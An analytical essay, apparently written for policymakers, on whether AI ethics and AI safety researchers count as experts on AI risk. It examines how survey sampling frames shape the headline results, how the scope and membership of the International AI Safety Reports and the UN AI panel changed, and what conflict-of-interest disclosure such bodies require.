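Rules can help the companies too. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford a $10 million audit, but a start-up with $5 million can't. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* makes a similar point about the regulations that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg supported in 2023. On 29 September 2026, after weeks of dire warnings from executives, several of those executives signed a voluntary safety standard with President Trump at the White House. Most companies would presumably choose voluntary standards. But the warnings have also strengthened support for bills that would let the government block a company's models, which companies are unlikely to want.

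This version of the charge is plausible, and it gives governments a good reason to keep liability rules and to ask companies for evidence behind their warnings. It has little bearing on academics with no stake in the companies. Safety researchers employed by Anthropic or OpenAI should declare that interest before joining a panel, and so should ethics researchers employed by Microsoft.

### People who refuse the division

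In a version of the essay published as a book chapter in 2026, Häggström concludes that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. He thinks both groups should unite against accelerationists, people such as Andreessen who want fewer restraints on AI. He also advises safety researchers to talk less about future generations, because ethics researchers are more likely to respond to the possibility that AI will kill people alive today. A common opponent gives the groups a reason to cooperate, as the alliance over state laws showed, but it doesn't give them the same beliefs.

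In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued instead that only a sociotechnical approach, one that treats an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. On this view, safety researchers need social scientists to do their own job properly. Raji and Dobbe's account of the Uber crash is a good example, since the faulty software was only part of the cause. Around the same time, Nelson endorsed a working group's position, reported by VentureBeat, that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention.

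*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already tried to connect the two subjects, with an argument similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account. An essay republished by OODA Loop instead objects that the idea of a "schism" is ahistorical. That is mostly right about the past, since the two fields grew up separately, but people from separate fields can still be experts on the same question.

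In the autumn of 2026, journalists tended to present ethics researchers as critics of the industry. Democracy Now! introduced Gebru as a leading critic when she won a Right Livelihood Award, and Wired called the person who made the bridge comparison one of AI's "fiercest critics". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeated the distraction argument, this time with data centres and military AI as the neglected harms. McQue's guide to the factions put Gebru's portrait beside those of Amodei, Hinton, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the White House adviser David Sacks and Steve Bannon. That grouping makes sense in a guide to a political argument, but two of the six are political figures, and readers can't tell from it who knows how to audit a model. Officials who adopt the label "critic" may forget to ask what the person knows, because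 the label describes only the person's position.

### Telling criticism from exclusion

Four questions help when someone says that a person or group should not count as expert:

1. Would the objection still make sense if nobody knew who paid the person or how they voted?
2. Does it identify something that others can check?
3. Would the same rule exclude people on the critic's own side?
4. Does it concern the question that the expert will have to answer?

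In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru calls AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy". The charge of sloppiness holds up well. Gebru means, among other things, that researchers test models on the same data used to train them, which can make a weak model look strong. Anyone with access to the data can check this, it applies equally to both fields, and it matters for almost any question about what a model can do. The charge that research is "corporate-driven" can't be checked in the same way, although it is a good reason to ask for the data.

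Whether an objection to someone's expertise is reasonable also depends on what the panel has to judge. "She has never trained a model" is a reasonable objection to someone judging whether a training method produces deception. But if the panel is judging whether a welfare office should use the finished system, the same objection would exclude the people who know most about welfare offices.

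## Choosing whom to survey as AI experts

People who argue about which group has standing often cite polls of "AI experts". Alexander used one to argue that fear of extinction isn't a corporate plot, while Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used another to argue that researchers mostly worry about other things. Ethics researchers could influence such results only if they were in the sampling frame, the list of people the pollsters could invite.

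### Who could answer each survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest results come from the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cited. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest such survey at the time, although the project's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. For 2023, AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), but not FAccT or AIES, and it describes the other years' surveys as very similar.

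An ethics researcher could therefore take part only if they had also published at one of the six venues. A computer scientist who writes fairness algorithms is much more likely to have done so than a lawyer who studies welfare software.

Alexander reports that in 2024, over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2116. More than half of them also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, so social harms clearly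 worry many people who have never published at FAccT.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, deliberately included ethics researchers. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, it drew its list of experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. The conferences also included NeurIPS, AAAI and trade events such as the AI Summit New York. Pew emailed 7,933 people in the United States in 2024, and 1,013 answered.

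According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

Pew's finding that 56% of respondents expected a positive impact doesn't show that FAccT authors are optimists, because the sample may have included few of them. Pew breaks down its respondents by gender, race, employment and sector, but not by conference. If ethics researchers made up 10% of the sample and none of them expected a positive impact, the share among everyone else would be 62% (56 / 0.9), so including them would have lowered the overall figure by only about six points.

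Pew's frame would also have missed safety researchers who write only on forums.

O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers had about 4,250 participants, 53% more than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts criticises it for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, and for not being transparent about how it chose its population. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so it has an interest in the comparison. But if it is right about transparency, readers can't tell whether FAccT authors were eligible.

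The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel instead of sending a mass mailing. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the members as top AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a good forecasting record. An ethics researcher could qualify as a scientist or a policy researcher, but ethics is not a listed category. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. Economists are well placed to judge how that would affect employment, but less well placed to judge which applicants a hiring program wrongly rejects.

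Field's survey of 111 people had the loosest eligibility rule. Anyone with a peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate machine-learning work could qualify, which would include most ethics researchers. But Field sent most of the 1,090 invitations to NeurIPS authors, and recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study. He made no similar effort to find ethics researchers, and asked nothing about bias or jobs.

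| Survey | Respondents | Could FAccT and AIES authors take part? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Only if they also published at a leading general AI venue |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 | Yes, both conferences were in the frame |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,250 | Unclear, if AI Impacts' complaint is right |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | Yes, but Field invited mostly NeurIPS authors |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A standing panel | Possibly, as scientists or policy researchers |

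The large conference surveys are also a poor way to find out whether safety and ethics researchers agree, because most people who publish at NeurIPS don't study AI's harms. Only 10.3% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The surveys are still good evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

### Why the results on extinction look so different

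O'Donovan and colleagues let people describe their worries in their own words, then sorted thousands of answers by hand. The main coder, writing for Responsible AI UK, found the concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than stories about extinction suggest. Intelligibberish, an anonymous site, titled its 2026 article on the survey *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The 3% figure seems incompatible with AI Impacts' finding that over half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster.

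Both results could be right even if the two surveys had reached the same people. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity but worry much more day to day about fake scientific papers. AI Impacts would count this person among the majority, while O'Donovan and colleagues would record a worry about misinformation. The difference between 3% and over half is therefore poor evidence that one survey reached more ethics researchers than the other.

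Both formats can mislead. People answer an open question with what is on their mind, which may depend on last week's news. When a question describes extinction and asks for a number, people who had never thought about extinction may still give one. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. That is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers were probably quick guesses.

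The result also depends on which average is reported. On one version of the question, the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the median would be 5% even if one researcher said 5% and the rest were split evenly between 1% and 50%, so it doesn't show that researchers agree on 5%.

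Self-selection can have a much larger effect than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event about the risk answered a question almost identical to one in AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress since that survey may explain some of the difference between the results, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried about the risk.

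Even among leading researchers, views can differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A pollster could therefore make leading researchers appear more or less alarmed about such growth by changing the ratio of company researchers to academics, even if the sample included no ethics researchers.

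### Field's two clusters

Field asked people how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI and found that their answers tended to form two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a misbehaving system. They knew less about alignment research and wanted AGI sooner than people in the second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The second group expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

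These clusters describe opinions more than separate groups of people. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

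Many ethics researchers also don't clearly fit into any of the clusters. Someone who sees AI as a tool that companies misuse would probably agree that it has no goals of its own and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those answers would place a person who wants to ban emotion detection in the same cluster as people who want AGI as soon as possible. Field's questions concern what the system might do, so they can't capture disagreement about whether harm starts with the system or the company. One respondent raised the point anyway, writing that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

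Field thinks that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and the survey gives this some support. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If the sceptics have never encountered the arguments, their opinions on loss of control deserve less weight.

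But people also learn the vocabulary of the subject they work in. In Field's sample, 44% of academics knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling how variables depend on one another, but this doesn't show that they were ignorant about machine learning. Safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some of the harder machine-learning terms. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about it.

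Knowing the terms is also an imperfect test of understanding the ideas. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% expected advanced systems to develop the drives it partly describes. Many of them must have reached that view without the jargon.

Field tested whether reading would change minds. He gave each person one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need an explanation, because just 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a short excerpt can't replace months of study.

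Not knowing these safety terms is a serious gap only for someone who has to judge the risk of losing control of AI. The survey would have been fairer if it had also tested terms from ethics, such as "disparate impact", which is when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Safety researchers might have seemed uninformed on those terms.

Field's comparisons between professions need particular caution because the averages for safety researchers almost certainly come from seven people. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.27 for academics. All nine published averages for safety researchers equal a whole number divided by seven when rounded (1.57 is 11/7).

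### How adding ethics researchers changes the result

The effect of the frame is easiest to see with invented numbers. As an illustration, suppose a pollster asks 60 safety researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar, then adds 40 ethics researchers to the sample:

| Answer | Safety researchers | Ethics researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 22 | 22 |
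| 1% | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 5% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 20% | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

The median safety researcher gives a 20% chance of extinction. In the combined sample the median is 5%, even though no one has changed their estimate. The share who give at least 10% drops from 70% (42 of 60) to 46% (46 of 100). A newspaper could honestly report that most experts see a serious chance of extinction if it surveyed only the safety researchers, but that most don't if it used the combined sample.

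For a percentage, the general rule is

combined share = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *q*

where *w* is the ethics researchers' share of the sample, *p* is the percentage of safety researchers who give a certain answer and *q* is the percentage of ethics researchers who do. With *p* = 70 and *q* = 10, the majority disappears once ethics researchers make up more than a third of the sample.

Adding ethics researchers to the survey can create a majority on another question. If 40% of the safety researchers and 95% of the ethics researchers are very concerned about biased decisions, the combined figure is 62%. A pollster who left out the ethics researchers would report that most experts are not very concerned about biased decisions.

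In a large survey of conference authors, ethics researchers would be a much smaller share. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023. If it had added 1,000 authors from FAccT and AIES, and they had replied at the same rate as everyone else, they would have been about 4.8% of the respondents and could not have moved any percentage by more than 4.8 points. But if 51% of the original respondents had answered at least 10%, and only a tenth of the newcomers had, the combined share would have been 49%. The median would then have fallen below 10%, perhaps to 5%, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

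### What to report

A survey designer should state the sampling frame next to the headline result. "Authors at six machine-learning venues" is clumsier than "AI experts", but it lets readers see who was excluded. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. That follows if the pollsters invited a broad range of researchers, but not if they started from a list of people already known to be worried.

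Results by subgroup are even more useful, because readers who disagree about whether ethics researchers count as experts can calculate their own totals. In the illustration, a reader who would weight the two groups equally can average 70% and 10% to get 40%. The designer has to ask respondents what they work on and let them choose more than one subject, since sorting them afterwards by keywords or co-authors puts many in the wrong group. Each subgroup's size should appear beside its result, so that readers don't assume the answers of seven people represent a whole profession. Pew could similarly publish its answers by conference, combining the smallest conferences to protect respondents' privacy.

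Surveys also need to ask about each risk separately. In the study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered 24 kinds of risk, 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of only those risks they had expertise in. With this design, someone who audits hiring software would rate discrimination and leave loss of control to others, so neither group would dilute the other's answers.

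All 272 experts also picked the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5% (3 of 24), so even the top risk got only about twice the support expected by chance. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th for severity among the people who had studied them.

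Specialists may overrate the risks they study. A survey designer can check for this by asking all respondents about every risk and reporting the specialists' answers separately. If fairness auditors and alignment researchers both rated discrimination as severe, the result would be more convincing than either group's rating alone.

The report should also keep the question's exact meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. According to an update on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording to match the question after a reader objected. With a question like that, adding ethics researchers to the panel would change the result in two ways,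 because they would make their own predictions and everyone else would have to predict what they will say.

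## Choosing members and subjects for official expert bodies

Whoever sets up an official expert body on AI has to choose its members and, separately, the risks they may assess. A government can put a fairness researcher on a panel but leave fairness out of the panel's remit, or ask a panel of security specialists for a chapter on discrimination. Finding out whether governments treat ethics researchers as experts on AI risk therefore requires looking at both a body's members and its subjects.

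### Two International AI Safety Reports

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presented the work of 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The writers included Deborah Raji; Hoda Heidari, who studies fairness in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; and Emma Strubell, who is known for measuring the energy used to train language models. Separate sections on bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright together took up 29 of the 87 pages on particular risks.

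A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published a second edition without any of those four sections.

| Subject | First report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8 pages | No section |
| Privacy | 5 pages | No section |
| Environment | 11 pages | No section |
| Copyright | 5 pages | No section |
| Market concentration | 5 pages | No section |
| Labour market | 9 pages | 5 pages |
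| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 pages |

Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, for two main reasons. Scientists understand these risks least, so policymakers gain most from a careful review of them. Other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, could assess the broader concerns about rights, fairness, accountability and privacy that the governments at Bletchley had also recognised. Neither reason implies that bias is unimportant or unrelated to safety.

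The first reason is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues don't apply it very strictly. They kept a section on scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, even though they say it is well documented that these harms occur. It is hard to see why a faked photograph counts as a frontier risk when a chatbot that gives worse medical advice in some languages does not.

The second reason relied on the UN panel, which had not started work when the report came out in February 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members that month, and they first met on 3 March. Nobody could know in February how much attention they would give to bias or copyright.

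The contributors changed less than the subjects did. Raji, Heidari and Strubell are not among the second report's writers, but their absence may be unrelated to the new scope. Heidari joined the UN panel that month, for example. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the idea of accumulative existential risk, joined the writing group. So did Shalaleh Rismani, who has worked with Roel Dobbe on ways to find hazards in AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson stayed on as senior advisers.

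These ethics researchers had plenty to contribute to a report on frontier risks. Such a report covers subjects that many ethics researchers know well, including how companies manage risk, how competition makes them hurry and how incident reporting works. But readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from its contents. If a panel that includes specialists in discrimination publishes nothing on discrimination, the subject may simply have been outside its scope.

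### Dobbe's criticism of the first report

The first report covered the ethics field's subjects, but this did not satisfy everyone who works on them. A week after it appeared, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised how the report's writers understood safety. Dobbe, who wrote about the Uber and Watson failures with Raji, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules.

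The report's glossary defined safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe replied that this confuses safety with reliability. A reliable component can still be part of a dangerous system, as when someone uses an accurate face-recognition program to persecute a minority. A system can also be safe despite an unreliable component. Aviation weather models are sometimes wrong, but crews update the forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes.

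Suppose, for illustration, that a model misses one storm in 100, and crews with live measurements catch 99 of every 100 it misses. The crews then fly unexpectedly into one storm in 10,000. If an airline stopped these checks when it bought a model that missed only one storm in 1,000, its crews would fly into unexpected storms ten times as often.

Dobbe also objected to the phrase "unintended harm", which the writers had used for malfunctions, including bias, that hurt people even though the user meant no harm. Dobbe argued that developers can foresee a malfunction once it is known, so they should not leave it to ordinary users to spot. Finally, Dobbe complained that the writers listed risks without explaining how they had chosen them or saying whether any were missing.

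Some dangers of an AI model hardly depend on where people use it. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous almost anywhere, so it is worth testing the model itself. Dobbe goes too far in concluding that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron on the grounds that nobody can establish that software is safe without knowing where people will use it.

The complaint about how risks are chosen is stronger, and it still partly applies. When Bengio and colleagues explain the second report's scope, they give reasons but mention "extensive consultation" without naming the people they consulted.

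The second report is closer than the first to Dobbe's view on method. The first ended with a part on "technical approaches to risk management". The second adds sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient, and Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers. It covers fewer of the ethics field's subjects than the first but takes more account of organisations and institutions, as ethics researchers have long asked.

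### Who sits on the UN panel

The UN filled its Scientific Panel on AI through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the UN's FAQ page. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for terms that run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

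The UN's first criterion for choosing panel members was expertise. It also wanted a mix of disciplines, regions, genders, and developing and developed countries, and it considered governments' nominations. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres said the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

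A panel chosen this way has to satisfy governments as well as scientists. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, calls the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility fragile. A panel of the 40 most-cited alignment researchers might know more about deceptive models, but many governments would probably ignore it.

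None of these rules sets a balance between safety and ethics. The UN groups members' backgrounds under technical AI, "applied AI, safety and infrastructure" and "AI policy, ethics and impact", so it treats both fields as relevant.

At least two members, Heidari and Aleksandra Korolova, have a background in fairness research. Korolova is a computer scientist at Princeton who works on privacy and on audits of online advertising. She and her colleagues found that Facebook's system could show job and housing adverts to audiences skewed by gender and race, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. A broader count would include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who has written an introduction to AI ethics, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives and rights online. Bengio is the member best known for work on loss of control, and few if any of the others work mainly on alignment.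 The panel's membership therefore leans at least as much towards ethics as towards alignment.

The nationality rule has less effect than it seems to. The UN lists Heidari under Iran and Korolova under Latvia, but both work at American universities. An official who wants a range of experience should also look at where candidates trained and who employs them.

At least five members of the UN panel also contributed to the first International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Bengio also chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three bodies that loss of control is a serious risk would be weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups of experts.

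### What the UN panel's report covers

In July 2026 the members published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They organised their findings into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
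- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Much of this is familiar to ethics researchers. The members report growing evidence that badly designed or tested systems contribute to discrimination, citing three papers that all appeared at FAccT. They report that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. They also describe a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

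The members also treat the two fields together. They list bias as an alignment risk, along with deception and loss of control, and they cite a FAccT paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous systems when they discuss AI agents.

The General Assembly set one firm limit, barring the panel from assessing military AI. A fairness researcher on the panel could study errors in a police force's face-recognition program but not the same errors in an army's targeting system.

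The report covers many subjects in about 40 pages of text. Bias gets a few sentences, compared with eight pages in the first International AI Safety Report, and copyright gets only passing mentions. Bengio and colleagues had pointed to the UN panel as a place for the broader concerns, but so far the panel has not made up for what they left out. That may change, since the members had only three months after their first meeting to write this report, and they plan a separate brief on the environment. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, their next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027.

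Within a week, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had prioritized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harm from existing systems thinly. They noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

They are mostly right about the emphasis. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio warned that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But the findings also give loss of control only a few lines, while rights and individual flourishing each have their own domain. Tucker and colleagues make a better point about method. Like Dobbe, they wanted to know how the experts had selected and ranked their subjects. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a subject comes first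 because the evidence is stronger or because an influential member studies it.

They also disliked how the panel reported agreement. The members wrote that the text represents a broad consensus and that nobody has to endorse every point, but they did not say who disagreed about what. For the political scientist, this makes the report nearly useless as evidence of shared beliefs, because forty people can accept a text that mentions both discrimination and loss of control while disagreeing about which matters more.

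### Salvaggio on the definition of AI

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as having "human-defined objectives" and being "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it removed both phrases in 2023. The EU restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act the next year, but the UN panel omitted it and did not mention objectives. Salvaggio worries that governments will copy a definition in which nobody builds or directs the system, and attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk.

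The wording did change, but Bengio probably doesn't explain most of the change, since the OECD removed "human-defined" more than two years before the panel met. Elsewhere, the panel's members also make clear who is responsible. They call design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and complain that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill".

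Still, Salvaggio's practical worry is reasonable, because lawmakers often borrow definitions without the pages that follow. A court applying such a law to a benefits program would find nothing in the definition about the agency that chose the program's targets. The panel included fairness researchers and still produced this wording, so giving ethics researchers seats doesn't guarantee that a report will describe AI as they would.

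### Conflicts of interest

The UN requires the panel's members to disclose any interests that might conflict with their work. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the UN had not published individual declarations. The UN had named the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture.

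They also thought it unclear whether governments could alter the panel's findings, as governments can when they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. According to the UN's FAQ page, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which at least partly answers this question.

In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

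Such ties are a good reason to publish declarations and to keep some members out of some decisions, but they are weaker evidence that the findings are wrong. That same month, the panel criticised OpenAI for overlooking basic cybersecurity in its brief on the Hugging Face breach. It is also hard to predict which way such ties would push a panel. A donor with shares in an AI company might want the panel to play down the company's failures, while a donor who also pays for safety research might want it to say more about catastrophe.

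Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, raises the separate problem of one person holding several roles. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Bengio's position as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that pays for a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly managed, but asks who checks the roles in combination.

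An official can avoid much of this by asking candidates for all their roles and funders and publishing the answers. Tucker and colleagues describe several models: the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a committee review confidential forms. Ethics researchers should face the same rules. Dignum disclosed having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

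### The British and American institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Only a few weeks earlier, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had co-signed a foreword to the first International AI Safety Report, which has eight pages on bias.

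The American government went further the next month. Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent a new agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The agency had removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it wanted from them, and told them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the government also took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. These changes hardly favored safety researchers over ethics researchers.

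The practical effect may have been smaller than the wording suggests. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that it had concentrated on national security from the start. Its staff tested models mainly for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and their results did not cover ordinary uses of AI. The institute's broad mandate, which Reed Albergotti had criticised for including privacy and workforce skills, seems to have had little influence on those tests. Reich also thought the British name change was probably only branding.

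Reich's account is useful but limited. He had left the American institute before the new instructions were issued. His remarks mostly concern tests by its own staff, whereas the instructions went to outside partners who might have studied discrimination. He also had no special knowledge of the British institute. Even if the British institute's staff carried on as before, researchers now knew not to ask it to support studies of bias.

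### Who narrowed the subjects

The political scientist needs to know who made each of these decisions, because a minister's decision is not evidence of what experts believe.

| Change | Who decided |
|---|---|
| British institute stops focusing on bias | Government |
| American institute drops fairness from its agreements | Government |
| UN panel may not assess military AI | Governments, in the General Assembly |
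| EU code moves discrimination to a secondary list | Independent experts, applying a law |
| Second International AI Safety Report drops bias, privacy, environment and copyright | The chair and writers, after consultation |

The British and American decisions provide almost no evidence about whether safety researchers consider bias part of their subject. The changes to the code and the International AI Safety Report provide slightly more, but the experts' reasons were compatible with taking bias seriously. The drafters of the code were interpreting a legal term, and Bengio and colleagues expected others to cover what they left out.

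The International AI Safety Report is the hardest case to classify. Its writers had full discretion over the content, but governments gave them their mandate. The British institute, which had stopped focusing on bias a year earlier, provides part of the report's secretariat, and Mila provides the rest. The institute's role is a good reason to ask how the new scope came about, but it doesn't show that British officials asked for it.

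### One panel, two panels or separate chapters

An official starting from scratch could appoint one mixed panel, two panels, or one panel whose specialists write separate chapters.

A mixed panel works best on problems that neither field can solve alone. Dobbe criticised the International AI Safety Report and the EU code for separating technical questions from social ones, because many accidents arise from the interaction between the two. If separate software and management groups had investigated the Uber crash, each might have found half of the problem and blamed the rest on the other group's area.

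The main drawback of a mixed panel is that a majority can control the agenda. Suppose a panel has eight safety researchers and four ethics researchers, and they choose six subjects by majority vote. If the eight safety researchers vote together, they can choose all six, even though the ethics researchers hold a third of the seats. Members also have to approve conclusions on matters they know little about, and may settle for wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

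Having two panels avoids this problem. Each can go into more depth, and the public can tell from its name what its advice covers. Separate panels suit questions that have little to do with each other, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer and whether a program that screens tenants breaks housing law.

But separate panels may each assume that the other is covering a subject, which is roughly what has happened to copyright. They may also give incompatible advice, with one telling companies to store users' conversations and the other telling companies to delete them. Having two panels also makes it easier for a government to close one. After the decisions in London and Washington, a government looking for savings seems more likely to close the fairness panel, although a minister can also remove fairness from a mixed panel's remit.

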